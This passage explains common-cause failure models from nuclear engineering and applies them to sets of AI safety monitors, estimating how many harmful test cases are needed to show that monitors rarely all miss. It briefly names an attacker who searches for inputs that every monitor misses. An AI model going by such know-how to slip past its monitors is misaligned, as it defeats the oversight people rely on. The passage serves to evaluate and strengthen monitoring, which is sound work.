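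More detailed models give a separate probability to each number of simultaneous failures. In the alpha-factor model, α₂ is the share of failure events that disable exactly two components in a group, α₃ the share that disable exactly three, and so on. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Idaho National Laboratory estimates these shares for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For one category of motor-driven pump, in groups of two, about 1.1% of failure events disabled both pumps. The share was 3.5% for failures with an environmental cause, such as debris or abnormal temperatures, and 1.5% for design faults. For a monitor, the closest equivalent to the environment is the text or activations it receives.

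Most common-cause events do not disable every redundant component. Of the 405 that the nuclear database recorded between 1997 and 2020, only 69 were complete failures. The number of events also fell over that period, from about 33 a year to about three. The decline is good for safety, but Ma and colleagues warn that it makes the probabilities harder to estimate. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) similarly notes that engineers generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often several fail together.

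Developers of monitors can create their own test cases, which gives them an advantage over nuclear engineers. If ten monitors fitted one of the two models in the table, 1,000 harmful cases would be enough to tell which, because about 6 would escape every monitor under graded difficulty and about 42 under a common cause. To show with 95% confidence that all the monitors together miss fewer than one harmful case in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent harmful cases, and at least one monitor would have to catch each of them. The result would apply only to cases like those in the test, so it would not cover new kinds of data or an attacker who searches for cases that every monitor misses.
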